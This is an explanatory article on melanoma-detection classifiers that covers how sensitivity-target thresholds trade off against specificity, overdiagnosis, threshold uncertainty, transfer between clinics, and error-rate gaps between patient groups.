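# False positives and overdiagnosis in skin-lesion classifiers set to a fixed sensitivity target

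## How a skin-lesion classifier turns a score into a decision

A skin-lesion classifier is a program that scores a photograph of a mole or other spot on the skin by how much it looks like melanoma, the skin cancer most likely to kill. To turn the score into a decision, someone has to pick a threshold, and any lesion that scores at or above it counts as suspicious. Developers often choose a threshold that meets a set target, such as catching 95 percent of melanomas, and accept however many harmless lesions it also flags.

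A threshold set to catch most melanomas can also flag many harmless lesions. In the PROVE-AI study (*Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence*, 2023), Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues tested an open-source classifier, ADAE, on 603 lesions from clinics in New York and New Jersey, using a threshold meant to catch 95 percent of melanomas. ADAE flagged 92 of the 95 melanomas and 318 of the 508 other lesions, about six in ten.

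ADAE (short for "All Data Are Ext"), built by Ha, Liu and Liu, won the 2020 contest of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which keeps a public archive of skin images and has run melanoma-detection contests since 2016. *Identifying Melanoma Images using EfficientNet Ensemble* (Ha, Liu and Liu, 2020) describes how ADAE averages the outputs of eighteen neural networks based on seven designs. They were trained on about 33,000 public images from the 2020 contest, under 2 percent of which showed melanoma, and 25,000 from earlier contests, about 18 percent of which showed it. Most of the networks learned to sort images into nine diagnoses, and the probability for "melanoma" became the score. Four of the eighteen also use information such as the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location on the body.

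### From image to pathology report

In one case from the Marchetti study, a dermatologist sees a dark spot on a patient's back, finds it suspicious and proposes a biopsy. A technician photographs the spot through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with a light that reduces reflection from the skin. This shows colours and structures in the upper layers of the skin that the naked eye can't see (Pham, Chan and colleagues, *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, 2026).

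A member of the study team uploads the picture along with the patient's age, sex and the body site. The software makes eight versions of the picture (four rotations, each with a mirror image) and feeds them to eighteen networks. Each network was trained five times, on different portions of the training data, so there are ninety outputs. The software averages their logarithms and, within a minute, returns a negative number. The closer that number is to zero, the more the lesion resembles melanoma.

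Marchetti and colleagues set the threshold before the study began, using the 10,982 test images from the 2020 contest, 261 of which were of melanomas. The procedure amounts to ranking the 261 melanoma scores from highest to lowest and setting the threshold at the 248th, so that 95 percent of the melanomas score at or above it. Benign lesions don't affect the threshold, which would be the same whether ten of them scored above it or ten thousand. The same threshold may not catch 95 percent of melanomas in other sets of lesions. It caught 93 percent of those in 147 earlier biopsies from the same hospital and 97 percent in the main study.

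In ordinary use, a doctor might biopsy a flagged lesion and only monitor an unflagged one. In this study, doctors biopsied all 603 lesions regardless of score, which made it possible to count the melanomas ADAE missed. The pathologists did not see the scores. When a pathology report was equivocal, two dermatologists reviewed it separately and a third settled any disagreement.

The pathologist's report is the reference standard for every figure that follows, but it is somewhat unreliable. *Overdiagnosis of Melanoma In Situ* (Greco, Di Guardo and colleagues, 2026) cites a German study in which eight expert pathologists looked at 792 suspicious lesions and all agreed on only 53.5 percent of them.

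### What to read off the counts

All 603 lesions fit in a small table.

| | Melanoma | Not melanoma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by ADAE | 92 | 318 | 410 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 190 | 193 |
| Total | 95 | 508 | 603 |

Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that the classifier flags, here 92 of 95, or 96.8 percent. Specificity is the share of non-melanomas that it does not flag, here 190 of 508, or 37.4 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of non-melanomas that it does flag, here 62.6 percent. In a given population, each threshold gives one pair of sensitivity and specificity, called the operating point.

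A false positive here is any flagged lesion without the target disease, so it may still be harmful. ADAE flagged every basal cell and squamous cell carcinoma in the study. These account for 22 of the 318 false positives because they are not melanoma, but they are skin cancers that a doctor would generally want to find.

Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of other lesions that it leaves unflagged. A patient with a flagged lesion wants to know how likely it is to be melanoma, which is the positive predictive value. ADAE flagged 410 lesions, and 92 of them were melanomas, so its positive predictive value was 22 percent. The inverse is the number needed to biopsy, meaning the number of biopsies performed for each melanoma found. If doctors had biopsied exactly the lesions that ADAE flagged, they would have needed about 4.5 biopsies per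 melanoma. They biopsied every lesion and needed 6.3.

These numbers all describe one threshold, whereas the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across every possible threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma scores higher than a randomly chosen non-melanoma. Random guessing gives 0.5. *Performance of Commercial Dermatoscopic Systems That Incorporate Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, Rosic and colleagues, 2024) treats values above 0.8 as clinically acceptable and values above 0.9 as highly accurate. ADAE scored 0.949 in the contest and 0.857 in the clinics, both comfortably above 0.8, yet it flagged six in ten non-melanomas. This can happen because the AUROC averages over every threshold, including ones that no doctor would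 use, so it can be respectable even when specificity is poor at high sensitivity.

The AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. It therefore does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risk and the observed frequency of melanoma. If a well-calibrated classifier assigns a 20 percent risk to each of a hundred lesions, about twenty of them will be melanomas. In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) criticize studies that check a classifier's fairness by AUROC alone, since a model can order patients well and still overstate the risk of a whole group.

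ADAE's contest version shows how far order and risk can drift apart. Ha and colleagues converted each network's outputs to ranks before averaging them. That was a sensible way to win a contest scored on order, but a rank of 0.9 means "higher than about 90 percent of the other images", which is nothing like a 90 percent chance of cancer. (Doctors aren't perfectly calibrated either. Before they saw any ADAE score, the dermatologists in the Marchetti study put the chance of melanoma at 20 percent on average, and the true share was 16 percent.)

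### Case mix and skin type

Case mix means which lesions reach the classifier. Every lesion in the Marchetti study had already worried a dermatologist enough to propose a biopsy, which explains the 16 percent. *Computer-Aided Decision Support for Melanoma Detection* (2015) covered 877 lesions that doctors cut out, of which 5 percent were melanomas. The proportion was far lower in the 2024 ISIC contest, whose results Kurtansky, Gillis and colleagues (2025) report in *Automated triage of cancer-suspicious skin lesions with 3D total-body photography*. The contest's images came from whole-body photographs and included nearly every visible spot, suspicious or not, with one melanoma per 3,744 lesions.

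The best AUROC for melanoma in that contest was 0.97, well above ADAE's in the clinics. Yet at 90 percent sensitivity, even the most precise entry flagged 262 lesions for each melanoma it found, compared with four or five for ADAE. When melanoma is as rare as it was in the contest, even a small false-positive rate produces far more false positives than true positives.

Case mix affects specificity as well as positive predictive value. Specificity doesn't depend on how many melanomas are in the sample, but it depends heavily on which non-melanomas are. Small, plain moles that wouldn't concern any dermatologist are easy to clear, but ADAE wasn't tested on them. Among the lesions it was tested on, it flagged 45 percent of ordinary moles, 74 percent of seborrheic keratoses (benign, waxy growths) and 87 percent of lentigines (flat brown spots, common on sun-damaged skin). The same software at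 the same threshold will therefore have a lower specificity in a clinic full of older patients with sun damage, which makes a specificity figure nearly useless without its case mix.

Skin type is also part of case mix. Most studies record it on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (burns most easily) to type VI (burns least). The scale describes how skin reacts to sunlight, but researchers widely use it as a stand-in for skin colour, and Dominique and colleagues use it to represent race. Pham and colleagues object to treating skin type, skin colour and race as interchangeable. They want researchers to measure skin tone where possible and not to substitute racial categories for pigmentation. Of the 435 patients in the Marchetti study, 240 had type II skin and 18 had type IV. Nobody with type V or VI had a lesion biopsied, so the 37 percent specificity is a figure for light skin.

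### Two meanings of "over-diagnosis"

Dominique and colleagues write that ADAE tends to "over-diagnose", citing its large number of false positives on the contest images. Cancer epidemiologists use "overdiagnosis" differently. Greco and colleagues define it as the detection of real disease that would never have caused symptoms, illness or death in the patient's lifetime.

A biopsy can reveal a false positive but not an overdiagnosis. When a classifier flags a benign mole, the pathologist finds benign tissue and the error is corrected, though the patient has had a worrying wait and is left with a scar. When it flags a melanoma that would never have caused harm, the pathologist confirms melanoma, the patient becomes a cancer patient, and nobody ever discovers that the treatment was unnecessary. *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening*, a review of research on screening,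 explains that doctors cannot distinguish a harmless case at early diagnosis from one that would later have caused symptoms.

In the table of counts, any overdiagnosed melanoma that the classifier flagged is one of the 92 true positives and raises sensitivity. Some of the 92 may well be overdiagnosed, since 49 of the 95 melanomas were in situ (confined to the outermost layer of the skin), the kind for which Greco and colleagues report the highest estimates of overdiagnosis. A classifier with perfect specificity would produce no false positives but could still produce a lot of overdiagnosis. From here on, "false positive" means a flagged lesion that is not melanoma, and "overdiagnosis" refers only to a biopsy-confirmed cancer that would never have harmed the patient.

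### Where the 95 percent comes from

The argument for a high sensitivity target is that missing a melanoma does more harm than removing a benign lesion. Møllersen, Zortea and colleagues (2017) write in *Comparison of computer systems and ranking criteria for automatic melanoma detection* that a missed melanoma can kill, whereas a benign lesion mistaken for melanoma usually leads to an unnecessary excision, which some patients "may find annoying".

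Garbe, Keim and colleagues (2026), in *Years of life lost in patients with a false-negative diagnosis*, estimate that patients whose melanoma was first missed lost an average of 8.2 years of life, or 6.9 by a second method of calculation. Of 9,063 melanoma patients in a German registry, 206 had such a miss, either by the doctor who examined the skin or by the pathologist who examined the tissue. They received the correct diagnosis a median of 24 months later. Ten-year survival from melanoma was 62 percent for these patients and 85 percent for those whose first diagnosis was correct.

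That probably overstates the harm from a typical miss. A mistaken all-clear enters the registry only after somebody discovers it, usually because the lesion changed or the cancer came back, so the registry leaves out missed melanomas that stayed harmless. Also, 38 percent of the missed melanomas were on the hands or feet, compared with 6 percent of the others, and melanomas there had worse survival whether or not they were missed. Still, even a quarter of the estimate would be two years of life, compared with a small scar.

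This argument supports a high sensitivity, but it doesn't explain why the target should be 95 percent. Møllersen and colleagues write that a system with 95 percent sensitivity misses one melanoma in twenty, and that "it is difficult to imagine that lower sensitivity is acceptable". They are judging how many misses people will tolerate, without counting the unnecessary biopsies that result. They also had precedent, because trials of two melanoma-detection devices, MelaFind in 2011 and Nevisense in 2014, had already measured specificity at high sensitivity.

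*Skin Lesion Analysis toward Melanoma Detection* (Gutman, Codella and colleagues, 2016) describes the first ISIC contest. The organisers calculated each entry's specificity at 95 and 98 percent sensitivity, but they ranked the entries by average precision, which summarises performance over all sensitivities from 0 to 100 percent. At its original threshold, the winning entry correctly classified 94 percent of the benign lesions but caught only 51 percent of the melanomas. Moving the threshold to catch 95 percent of the melanomas lowered its specificity to 23 percent.

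Møllersen and colleagues re-ranked the 25 entries by specificity at 95 percent sensitivity, and the official winner dropped to eleventh. The entry that had officially placed eleventh moved to first, with a specificity of 39 percent. They proposed that future contests rank systems by specificity at a fixed sensitivity of at least 95 percent, or by the part of the AUROC between 95 and 100 percent sensitivity.

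The specificity estimate can depend on very few melanomas, a problem they acknowledge for very high sensitivities. The test set held 75 melanomas, so 99 percent sensitivity allows a single miss. Even 95 percent allows only three, so the specificity figure depends on one odd-looking melanoma, the one with the fourth-lowest score. Their remedy is cross-validation, which repeats the calculation on different splits of the data.

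By 2024 ISIC had moved partway toward the 2017 proposal. Kurtansky and colleagues report that the organisers scored entries only on the part of the curve above 80 percent sensitivity, because clinical use requires few missed cancers. The target that year was any skin cancer, not just melanoma. A perfect entry would score 0.2, random guessing would score 0.02, and the winner scored 0.173. The 80 percent cut-off is still much looser than that proposal. Three quarters of the attainable score comes from sensitivities between 80 and 95 percent, a range that Møllersen and colleagues could not imagine anyone accepting.

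## How much specificity a sensitivity target costs

Fixing a classifier's sensitivity also fixes its specificity, which a simple model can estimate roughly. Suppose melanoma scores form a bell curve, and the scores of all other lesions form an overlapping bell curve of the same width, centered at a lower score. Melanomas that score below the classifier's threshold are missed, and other lesions that score above it are false positives. To catch more melanomas, the developer has to lower the threshold, which also produces more false positives.

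Statisticians call this the binormal model, and *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) describes it as by far the most common model of its kind. When both curves have the same width, the only unknown is the distance between their peaks, which can be calculated from the AUROC alone.

The derivation uses the Greek letter Φ (phi). Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above the mean. Half the curve lies below the mean, so Φ(0) is 0.5, and Φ(1.645) is 0.95. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a share back into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645.

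1. Draw one melanoma and one other lesion at random and subtract the second score from the first. The differences form a bell curve centred on the distance between the two peaks. It is √2 times as wide as either original curve, because the variances add.
2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero, which is Φ(distance ÷ √2). The distance between the peaks is therefore √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC). *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) gives a short proof.
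3. To catch the target share of melanomas, the threshold must lie Φ⁻¹(target sensitivity) below the melanoma peak.
4. Subtracting the second distance from the first gives the threshold's position relative to the other peak, and Φ turns that position into the share of non-melanomas below the threshold, which is the specificity.

specificity = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − Φ⁻¹(target sensitivity))

At ADAE's AUROC of 0.857 in the clinics, the melanoma and non-melanoma peaks are about 1.51 standard deviations apart. A 95 percent sensitivity target puts the threshold 1.645 standard deviations below the melanoma peak. That is slightly below the non-melanoma peak, so more than half of the non-melanomas score above the threshold.

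| Sensitivity target | Specificity at AUROC 0.857 | Specificity at AUROC 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 93% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% |
| 95% | 45% | 75% |
| 99% | 21% | 50% |

Specificity falls fastest over the last few points of sensitivity. In a sample like the one in the Marchetti study, with 95 melanomas and 508 other lesions, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.857 adds about 8 false positives for each extra melanoma found when the target rises from 80 to 90 percent. Going from 90 to 95 percent adds about 15 for each, and going from 95 to 99 percent adds about 32. The lowest-scoring melanomas are few and have widely spaced scores, so the threshold has to drop a long way to reach each one, through a range where other lesions are common. A classifier with an AUROC of 0.95 starts from a higher specificity but still loses 25 points of it when the target rises from 95 to 99 percent.

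Real classifiers show much the same pattern. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triaging of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (2024) tested a model that picks out complex cases among pigmented skin lesions. Its specificity was 83 percent at 95 percent sensitivity, 71 percent at 98 and 66 percent at 99. Two bell curves of equal width that matched the first figure would give 71 and 61 percent for the other two. Møllersen and colleagues found that the best specificity of any entry in the 2016 ISIC contest fell from 39 percent at 95 percent sensitivity to 33 percent at 98 and 25 percent at 99.

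### How good the formula is

At ADAE's achieved sensitivity of 96.8 percent, the formula predicts a specificity of about 37 percent. Marchetti and colleagues observed 37.4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 33 to 42 percent, so the close match is partly luck.

Heinlein, Maron and colleagues tested ADAE in German university hospitals (*Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, 2024). Dominique and colleagues tested ADAE alongside the second- and third-placed contest entries and a simple baseline network, first on the 2020 contest images and then on the lesions from the Marchetti study.

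| Classifier and lesions | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity predicted | Specificity observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAE, Marchetti study | 0.857 | 96.8% | 37% | 37% |
| ADAE, German hospitals | 0.916 | 92.2% | 70% | 67% |
| ADAE, contest images | 0.949 | 95% | 75% | 71% |
| Second place, contest images | 0.949 | 95% | 75% | 77% |
| Third place, contest images | 0.953 | 95% | 77% | 79% |
| Baseline, contest images | 0.866 | 95% | 47% | 45% |
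| Second place, Marchetti lesions | 0.819 | 96% | 32% | 26% |
| Third place, Marchetti lesions | 0.704 | 96% | 16% | 10% |
| Baseline, Marchetti lesions | 0.735 | 96% | 19% | 12% |

The predicted specificity is within about four percentage points of the actual figure for the contest images, and for ADAE on every set of images. For the weaker classifiers on the clinic lesions, it is six or seven points too high, a large error when the actual figure is 10 or 12 percent. The prediction can also be too low. Nevus Doctor, an experimental system built by Møllersen's group, had an AUROC of 0.64 in the 2016 contest. Its predicted specificity at 95 percent sensitivity is 13 percent, but its actual specificity was 23 percent.

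One reason for such errors is that the two curves may differ in width. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows that, for two bell curves, the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity depends on the distance between the peaks and the ratio of the widths. A single AUROC can't determine both. Suppose the AUROC stays at 0.857 but melanoma scores are one and a half times as spread out as the others. Specificity at 80 percent sensitivity is still about 75 percent, but at 95 percent sensitivity it is 29 percent, compared with 45 percent when the widths are equal. If melanoma scores are only two-thirds as spread out as the others, specificity at 95 percent sensitivity is 57 percent. So even if both curves are bell-shaped, an AUROC of 0.857 is compatible with quite different specificities at the target.

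The bell-curve assumption fails when a few melanomas look benign. If a classifier separates 90 percent of melanomas perfectly from everything else, but the other 10 percent look exactly like ordinary moles, its AUROC is 0.95. For that AUROC, the formula gives 75 percent specificity at 95 percent sensitivity. But to reach 95 percent sensitivity, the classifier has to flag half of the lookalikes, and since it can't tell them from moles, it flags half of the moles too. Its true specificity is therefore 50 percent, and at 99 percent sensitivity it would be 10 percent.

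*Computer-Aided Decision Support for Melanoma Detection* compared Nevus Doctor with a commercial system called Mole Expert. Invasive melanomas scored clearly higher than benign moles, but the scores of in-situ melanomas overlapped with those of the moles. At 95 percent sensitivity, each system missed two melanomas. All four were in situ, and the dermatologist had diagnosed them as benign.

### False positives per melanoma

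The number of false positives for each melanoma found depends on the operating point and on how many non-melanomas there are:

false positives per melanoma found = (1 − specificity) ÷ sensitivity × (non-melanomas ÷ melanomas)

The next table applies the same operating point, 95 percent sensitivity and 45 percent specificity, to three groups of 100,000 lesions.

| Share that are melanoma | Melanomas found | False positives | False positives per melanoma found |
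|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 15,200 | 46,200 | 3 |
| 2.4% | 2,280 | 53,680 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 95 | 54,945 | 578 |

The 16 percent share comes from the Marchetti study, and the 2.4 percent share comes from the 2020 contest images. The 0.1 percent share only illustrates a service that photographs moles nobody is worried about, but it is still nearly four times the share in the 2024 contest. At 0.1 percent, a classifier would need a specificity of 99.7 percent to get back to three false positives per melanoma. With equal bell curves, that requires an AUROC of about 0.999.

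The table overstates the contrast somewhat because it holds specificity constant. When melanoma is rarer, more of the other lesions are usually easy to clear. On the contest images, ADAE's specificity was 71 percent, and it produced about 13 false positives per melanoma found, rather than 24. Case mix seems to explain most of the difference between its contest and clinic results. When Marchetti and colleagues kept only the contest images with a pathologist's diagnosis, the AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.854, almost exactly the same as in the clinics.

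A study of tuberculosis on chest X-rays isolates this effect better than any of the melanoma data. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad, 2026) tested four models on the same 200 tuberculosis images, first alongside 800 images of healthy people and then alongside 800 of people who had something else wrong. Only the comparison images changed, yet the AUROC of all four models fell, in one case from 0.95 to 0.65. A chest clinic would have learned very little from a specificity measured on healthy controls.

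### The price of certainty

A threshold that catches 95 percent of the melanomas in a developer's sample may catch a larger or smaller share of future ones, a possibility the discussion has so far ignored. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this problem with two equal bell curves. They drew 1,000 datasets and, for each, picked the threshold that kept the more serious error at or below 5 percent in the sample. Only about half of the thresholds kept the true error below 5 percent. Cross-validation, which Møllersen and colleagues suggested to stabilize contest rankings, did no better.

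If a developer sets the threshold to miss exactly five of 100 test melanomas, the true sensitivity will be below 95 percent about 62 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident of reaching the target, the developer can allow only one miss, which means catching 99 percent of the test melanomas. If the true sensitivity were exactly 95 percent, one miss or none would happen by chance 3.7 percent of the time, which is under the 5 percent limit for that level of confidence. Two misses or fewer would happen 12 percent of the time.

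Such a threshold will do slightly worse on new melanomas than on the ones that determined it, catching about 98 percent on average. At an AUROC of 0.857, that still lowers the predicted specificity from 45 to 29 percent. A larger sample makes certainty cheaper:

| Test melanomas | Misses allowed | Average sensitivity on new melanomas | Specificity at AUROC 0.857 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 98.3% | 27% |
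| 100 | 1 | 98.0% | 29% |
| 261 | 7 | 96.9% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 96.1% | 40% |

With fewer than 59 melanomas in the sample, only a threshold that flags every lesion can give this assurance, because catching all the melanomas is too likely to happen by chance. At its clinical threshold, ADAE missed 13 of the 261 contest melanomas, while the strict rule would have allowed no more than seven misses.

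Mukherjee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *OraRefer*, measured on real patients how much specificity is lost when a threshold must meet a sensitivity target with high assurance. Their classifier uses photographs of the mouth to identify patients to refer for possible cancer or for conditions that can precede it. The target was 90 percent sensitivity, and they had only 60 to 62 affected patients to set each threshold. When they required 95 percent assurance of meeting the target, the classifier detected 95 percent of affected patients at a specificity of 61 percent. When the threshold had to meet the target only on average, the classifier detected 91 percent, and specificity was 18 points higher, at 79 percent.

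The threshold that sacrifices less specificity comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that adjust a threshold for sample size. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the idea to errors such as the false-negative rate, the share of diseased cases missed. The adjustment is small. In an example from *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), a user with 1,000 cases who wants an error rate of at most 10 percent aims for 9.91 percent in the sample. With 100 melanomas and a 95 percent sensitivity target, the rule allows four misses instead of five. For ADAE's 261 melanomas, it would have moved the threshold by one melanoma.

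In exchange, the looser rule guarantees the target sensitivity only on average, over repeated draws of a new sample and a new patient. A hospital sets one threshold from one sample. If that sample contains 100 melanomas, the threshold has about a 44 percent chance of giving a sensitivity below 95 percent. A hospital that wants to rely on its own threshold needs the stricter rule.

Neither rule assumes a normal distribution, and both hold for small samples. But both assume exchangeability, which *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) explains informally as the calibration data being representative of the new case. For a melanoma classifier, the melanomas used to set the threshold must be like those it will be used to detect.

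Marchetti and colleagues designed their study to show that ADAE's sensitivity was above 90 percent, which is easier than showing that it reaches 95 percent. They calculated that 86 melanomas would give them an 80 percent chance of doing so if the true sensitivity was 95 percent. The study included 95 melanomas, and the confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 91.1 to 98.9 percent. This supports a sensitivity above 90 percent but leaves open whether ADAE meets its nominal 95 percent target.

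Small samples also make the specificity uncertain. *Computer-Aided Decision Support for Melanoma Detection* left out the obvious melanomas and set both systems to catch 21 of the remaining 22. Nevus Doctor had a specificity of 6 percent and Mole Expert 13 percent. Swapping one melanoma for another raised Nevus Doctor's specificity to 12 percent and lowered Mole Expert's to 7 percent, reversing their order.

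### Moving a threshold to another clinic

A threshold is a fixed number on the score scale, so it keeps its sensitivity only if melanomas elsewhere get similar scores. A different camera might raise or lower every score. In the bell-curve model with an AUROC of 0.857, suppose all scores rise by half a standard deviation. The threshold that caught 95 percent of melanomas now catches 98 percent, and specificity drops from 45 to 26 percent. If all scores fall by the same amount instead, sensitivity drops to 87 percent and specificity rises to 64 percent. The AUROC is 0.857 in all three cases, so a study that reports only the AUROC would not show these changes.

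Changes in case mix work differently. More sun-damaged skin lowers specificity but not sensitivity, as long as the kinds of melanoma stay the same. If the new clinic sees thinner, less obvious melanomas, sensitivity falls regardless of the benign lesions.

Scores also shift in other areas of medical imaging. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) applied thresholds from one collection of chest X-rays to another. One model's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42 percent to under 1 percent, although its AUROC for that finding was still above 0.82. A second model's sensitivity for collapsed lung tissue rose from 50 to 70 percent.

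A classifier that overshoots its sensitivity target can lose much of its specificity. In *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of NCCT Slice Classification* (2026), thresholds chosen for at least 90 percent sensitivity on one set of CT images reached 98 to 100 percent on the test set. One model's specificity there was between 5 and 37 percent, depending on the settings, and the other's was about 1 percent. When Akhtar and colleagues took thresholds set for 95 percent sensitivity and applied them to new sets of X-rays, only four of sixteen still reached it. Two of those four belonged to a general-purpose model that labelled nearly every image as tuberculosis.

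The shifts have been milder for ADAE. Heinlein and colleagues set its threshold for at least 85 percent sensitivity at one German hospital, and it caught 92 percent of melanomas at seven others. The first hospital contributed 97 melanomas, which leaves a standard error of nearly four points, so chance could account for part of the overshoot. That hospital also had its own combination of camera and dermatoscope, which could be another explanation, and the data can't separate the two. Marchetti and colleagues also ran ADAE on 408 biopsied lesions that were not in their main study, and it caught all 25 melanomas. Chance is an even better explanation for this apparent overshoot, because a classifier with a true sensitivity of 95 percent would catch all 25 about 28 percent of the time.

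Conformal methods don't solve the transfer problem, because the assumption behind them may not hold at a new clinic. *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (2026) used one to limit the share of each of twelve organs that a program missed when outlining them on CT scans. The limits held on scans from the original collection. On a different collection, with the limit set at 10 percent, only the bladder, liver and stomach stayed within it at a useful threshold. Both adrenal glands also stayed within the limit, but only because the program marked everything.

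A clinic could try to correct the threshold without waiting for diagnoses by comparing its scores with those from the original data. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) points out that each such method makes an assumption that may be false. Matching the new scores to the old assumes that disease is equally common in both places. Methods that estimate disease prevalence assume that diseased cases still get the same spread of scores, which a new scanner can change.

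Resetting the threshold with local diagnoses is more dependable. *TRUST* (2026), a study of breast screening, did this for a second dataset by choosing the threshold on 20 percent of the cases and testing it on the other 80 percent, without retraining the classifier. This is harder for melanoma because a clinic may have too few cases. To be 95 percent confident that sensitivity is at least 95 percent, it needs at least 59 local melanomas to set the threshold, and more to test it. At the large cancer centre in the Marchetti study, eleven dermatologists took nearly nine months to enrol 95 melanomas.

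## Why one threshold gives different error rates in different patient groups

A shift in scores between two clinics, or between two groups of patients in one clinic, can change sensitivity and specificity while the AUROC stays the same. Suppose the classifier has an AUROC of 0.857 in group A, where its threshold catches 95 percent of melanomas and clears 45 percent of other lesions. In group B, the same threshold clears only 26 percent. Several causes could produce this gap, and a separate threshold for group B corrects for some much better than others.

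### Where the gap comes from

The simplest cause is a shift in all the scores. If every lesion in group B scores half a standard deviation higher than it would in group A, sensitivity is 98 percent and specificity is 26 percent, the same as in a clinic whose camera raises every score by that much.

Equipment can cause such a shift. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) warn in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* that a new scanner or a software update can change clinically important performance measures even when the AUROC does not fall. If most of B's patients go to a clinic with a different camera, the camera's effect will look like an effect of the patient group. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* about test sets that combine data from several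 hospitals.

Another possibility is that only B's non-melanomas score higher, because they look more like melanoma. Specificity is again 26 percent, but B's melanomas score as they do in A, so sensitivity stays at 95 percent. The two bell curves are now closer together, so the AUROC falls to 0.76, and the classifier really is worse at telling B's melanomas from its non-melanomas. If B's melanomas instead look more benign and score half a standard deviation lower, sensitivity falls to 87 percent, specificity stays at 45 percent, and the AUROC is again 0.76.

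Differences in case mix can give two groups different error rates even if the classifier scores each kind of lesion the same way in both. If half of group B's non-melanomas score like those in group A, and the other half are sun-damage spots that score one standard deviation higher, group B's specificity is 29 percent and its AUROC is 0.75.

In the study by Marchetti and colleagues, one dermatologist biopsied about 17 lesions for every melanoma found, and ADAE's specificity on those lesions was 45 percent. Another biopsied about two per melanoma, and ADAE flagged all 27 of that doctor's non-melanomas, a specificity of zero. The second doctor had presumably biopsied only lesions that looked a lot like melanoma, so none of the non-melanomas were easy to rule out.

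If the groups differ only in how common melanoma is, sensitivity and specificity are the same across groups in this model, but a flagged lesion is less likely to be melanoma in the group where melanoma is rarer.

The table shows how each difference affects group B's results at group A's threshold. Score differences are in standard deviations, and melanoma makes up 16 percent of lesions in every row but the last.

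| How group B differs from A | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 0.86 | 95% | 45% | 25% |
| All scores 0.5 higher | 0.86 | 98% | 26% | 20% |
| Only non-melanomas score 0.5 higher | 0.76 | 95% | 26% | 20% |
| Only melanomas score 0.5 lower | 0.76 | 87% | 45% | 23% |
| Half of the non-melanomas score 1.0 higher | 0.75 | 95% | 29% | 20% |
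| Melanoma is 4% of lesions | 0.86 | 95% | 45% | 7% |

In practice, gaps in error rates often have several causes. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, studied gaps between racial groups in two large collections of chest X-rays. Black patients were several years younger on average than White patients, and a smaller share of their X-rays showed fluid around the lungs (33 percent compared with 41 percent in one collection). Resampling the test images to correct for differences in group size, age and disease prevalence removed part of the gap in error rates, but not all.

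### What a separate threshold can repair

If all of B's scores are half a standard deviation too high, the clinic can raise B's threshold by the same amount, which gives B the same 95 percent sensitivity and 45 percent specificity as A. Among 1,000 of B's lesions, 160 of them melanomas, the change prevents about 155 false positives but misses about 5 more melanomas, because the shift had pushed B's sensitivity above the target.

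Raising B's threshold works much less well if B's non-melanomas resemble melanoma. Raising it enough to clear 45 percent of them prevents the same 155 false positives, but sensitivity drops from 95 to 87 percent, and the clinic misses about 12 more melanomas per 1,000 lesions. No threshold lets B match A on both sensitivity and false-positive rate, because B's curve of one against the other lies entirely below A's.

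The clinic could still equalise both error rates by making the classifier worse for A. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), building on work by Hardt and colleagues, explain in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* that two groups can share only operating points on or below both groups' ROC curves. If B's curve is lower everywhere, a shared point can be no better than what B already has. Lowering A's specificity to 26 percent would close the gap but would not reduce the number of biopsies in B.

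The same limit applies when the gap comes from case mix. If group B has more lesions of a difficult kind, raising its threshold reduces false positives but misses more melanomas, as it would in any group. Only a classifier that separates those lesions better can reduce both errors. Lotfinia and colleagues found gaps between race groups in false-positive rates but not in AUROC within each hospital they tested. They make the same practical distinction, that a gap in ranking requires a better model but a gap at the threshold may not.

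Separate thresholds look more attractive in some other image tasks. *Fitzpatrick Thresholding for Skin Image Segmentation* (2025) proposes one threshold per skin-type group for software that outlines patches of psoriasis. Each group has a threshold at which the software's outline best overlaps the true patch, so using each group's best threshold can improve the results for all of them. A melanoma threshold has no such optimum until someone decides how many unnecessary biopsies are acceptable for each melanoma found.

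### Telling the causes apart

To find out why error rates differ between groups A and B, a clinic needs to compare AUROC, sensitivity and specificity together. If B has the same AUROC as A but higher sensitivity and lower specificity, its scores have probably shifted upward. If B has a lower AUROC but the same sensitivity, this suggests that its non-melanomas are harder to distinguish from melanoma. The clinic can then compare the groups within each type of lesion, such as moles or lentigines. If the difference disappears, it came from the different mix of lesions in each group.

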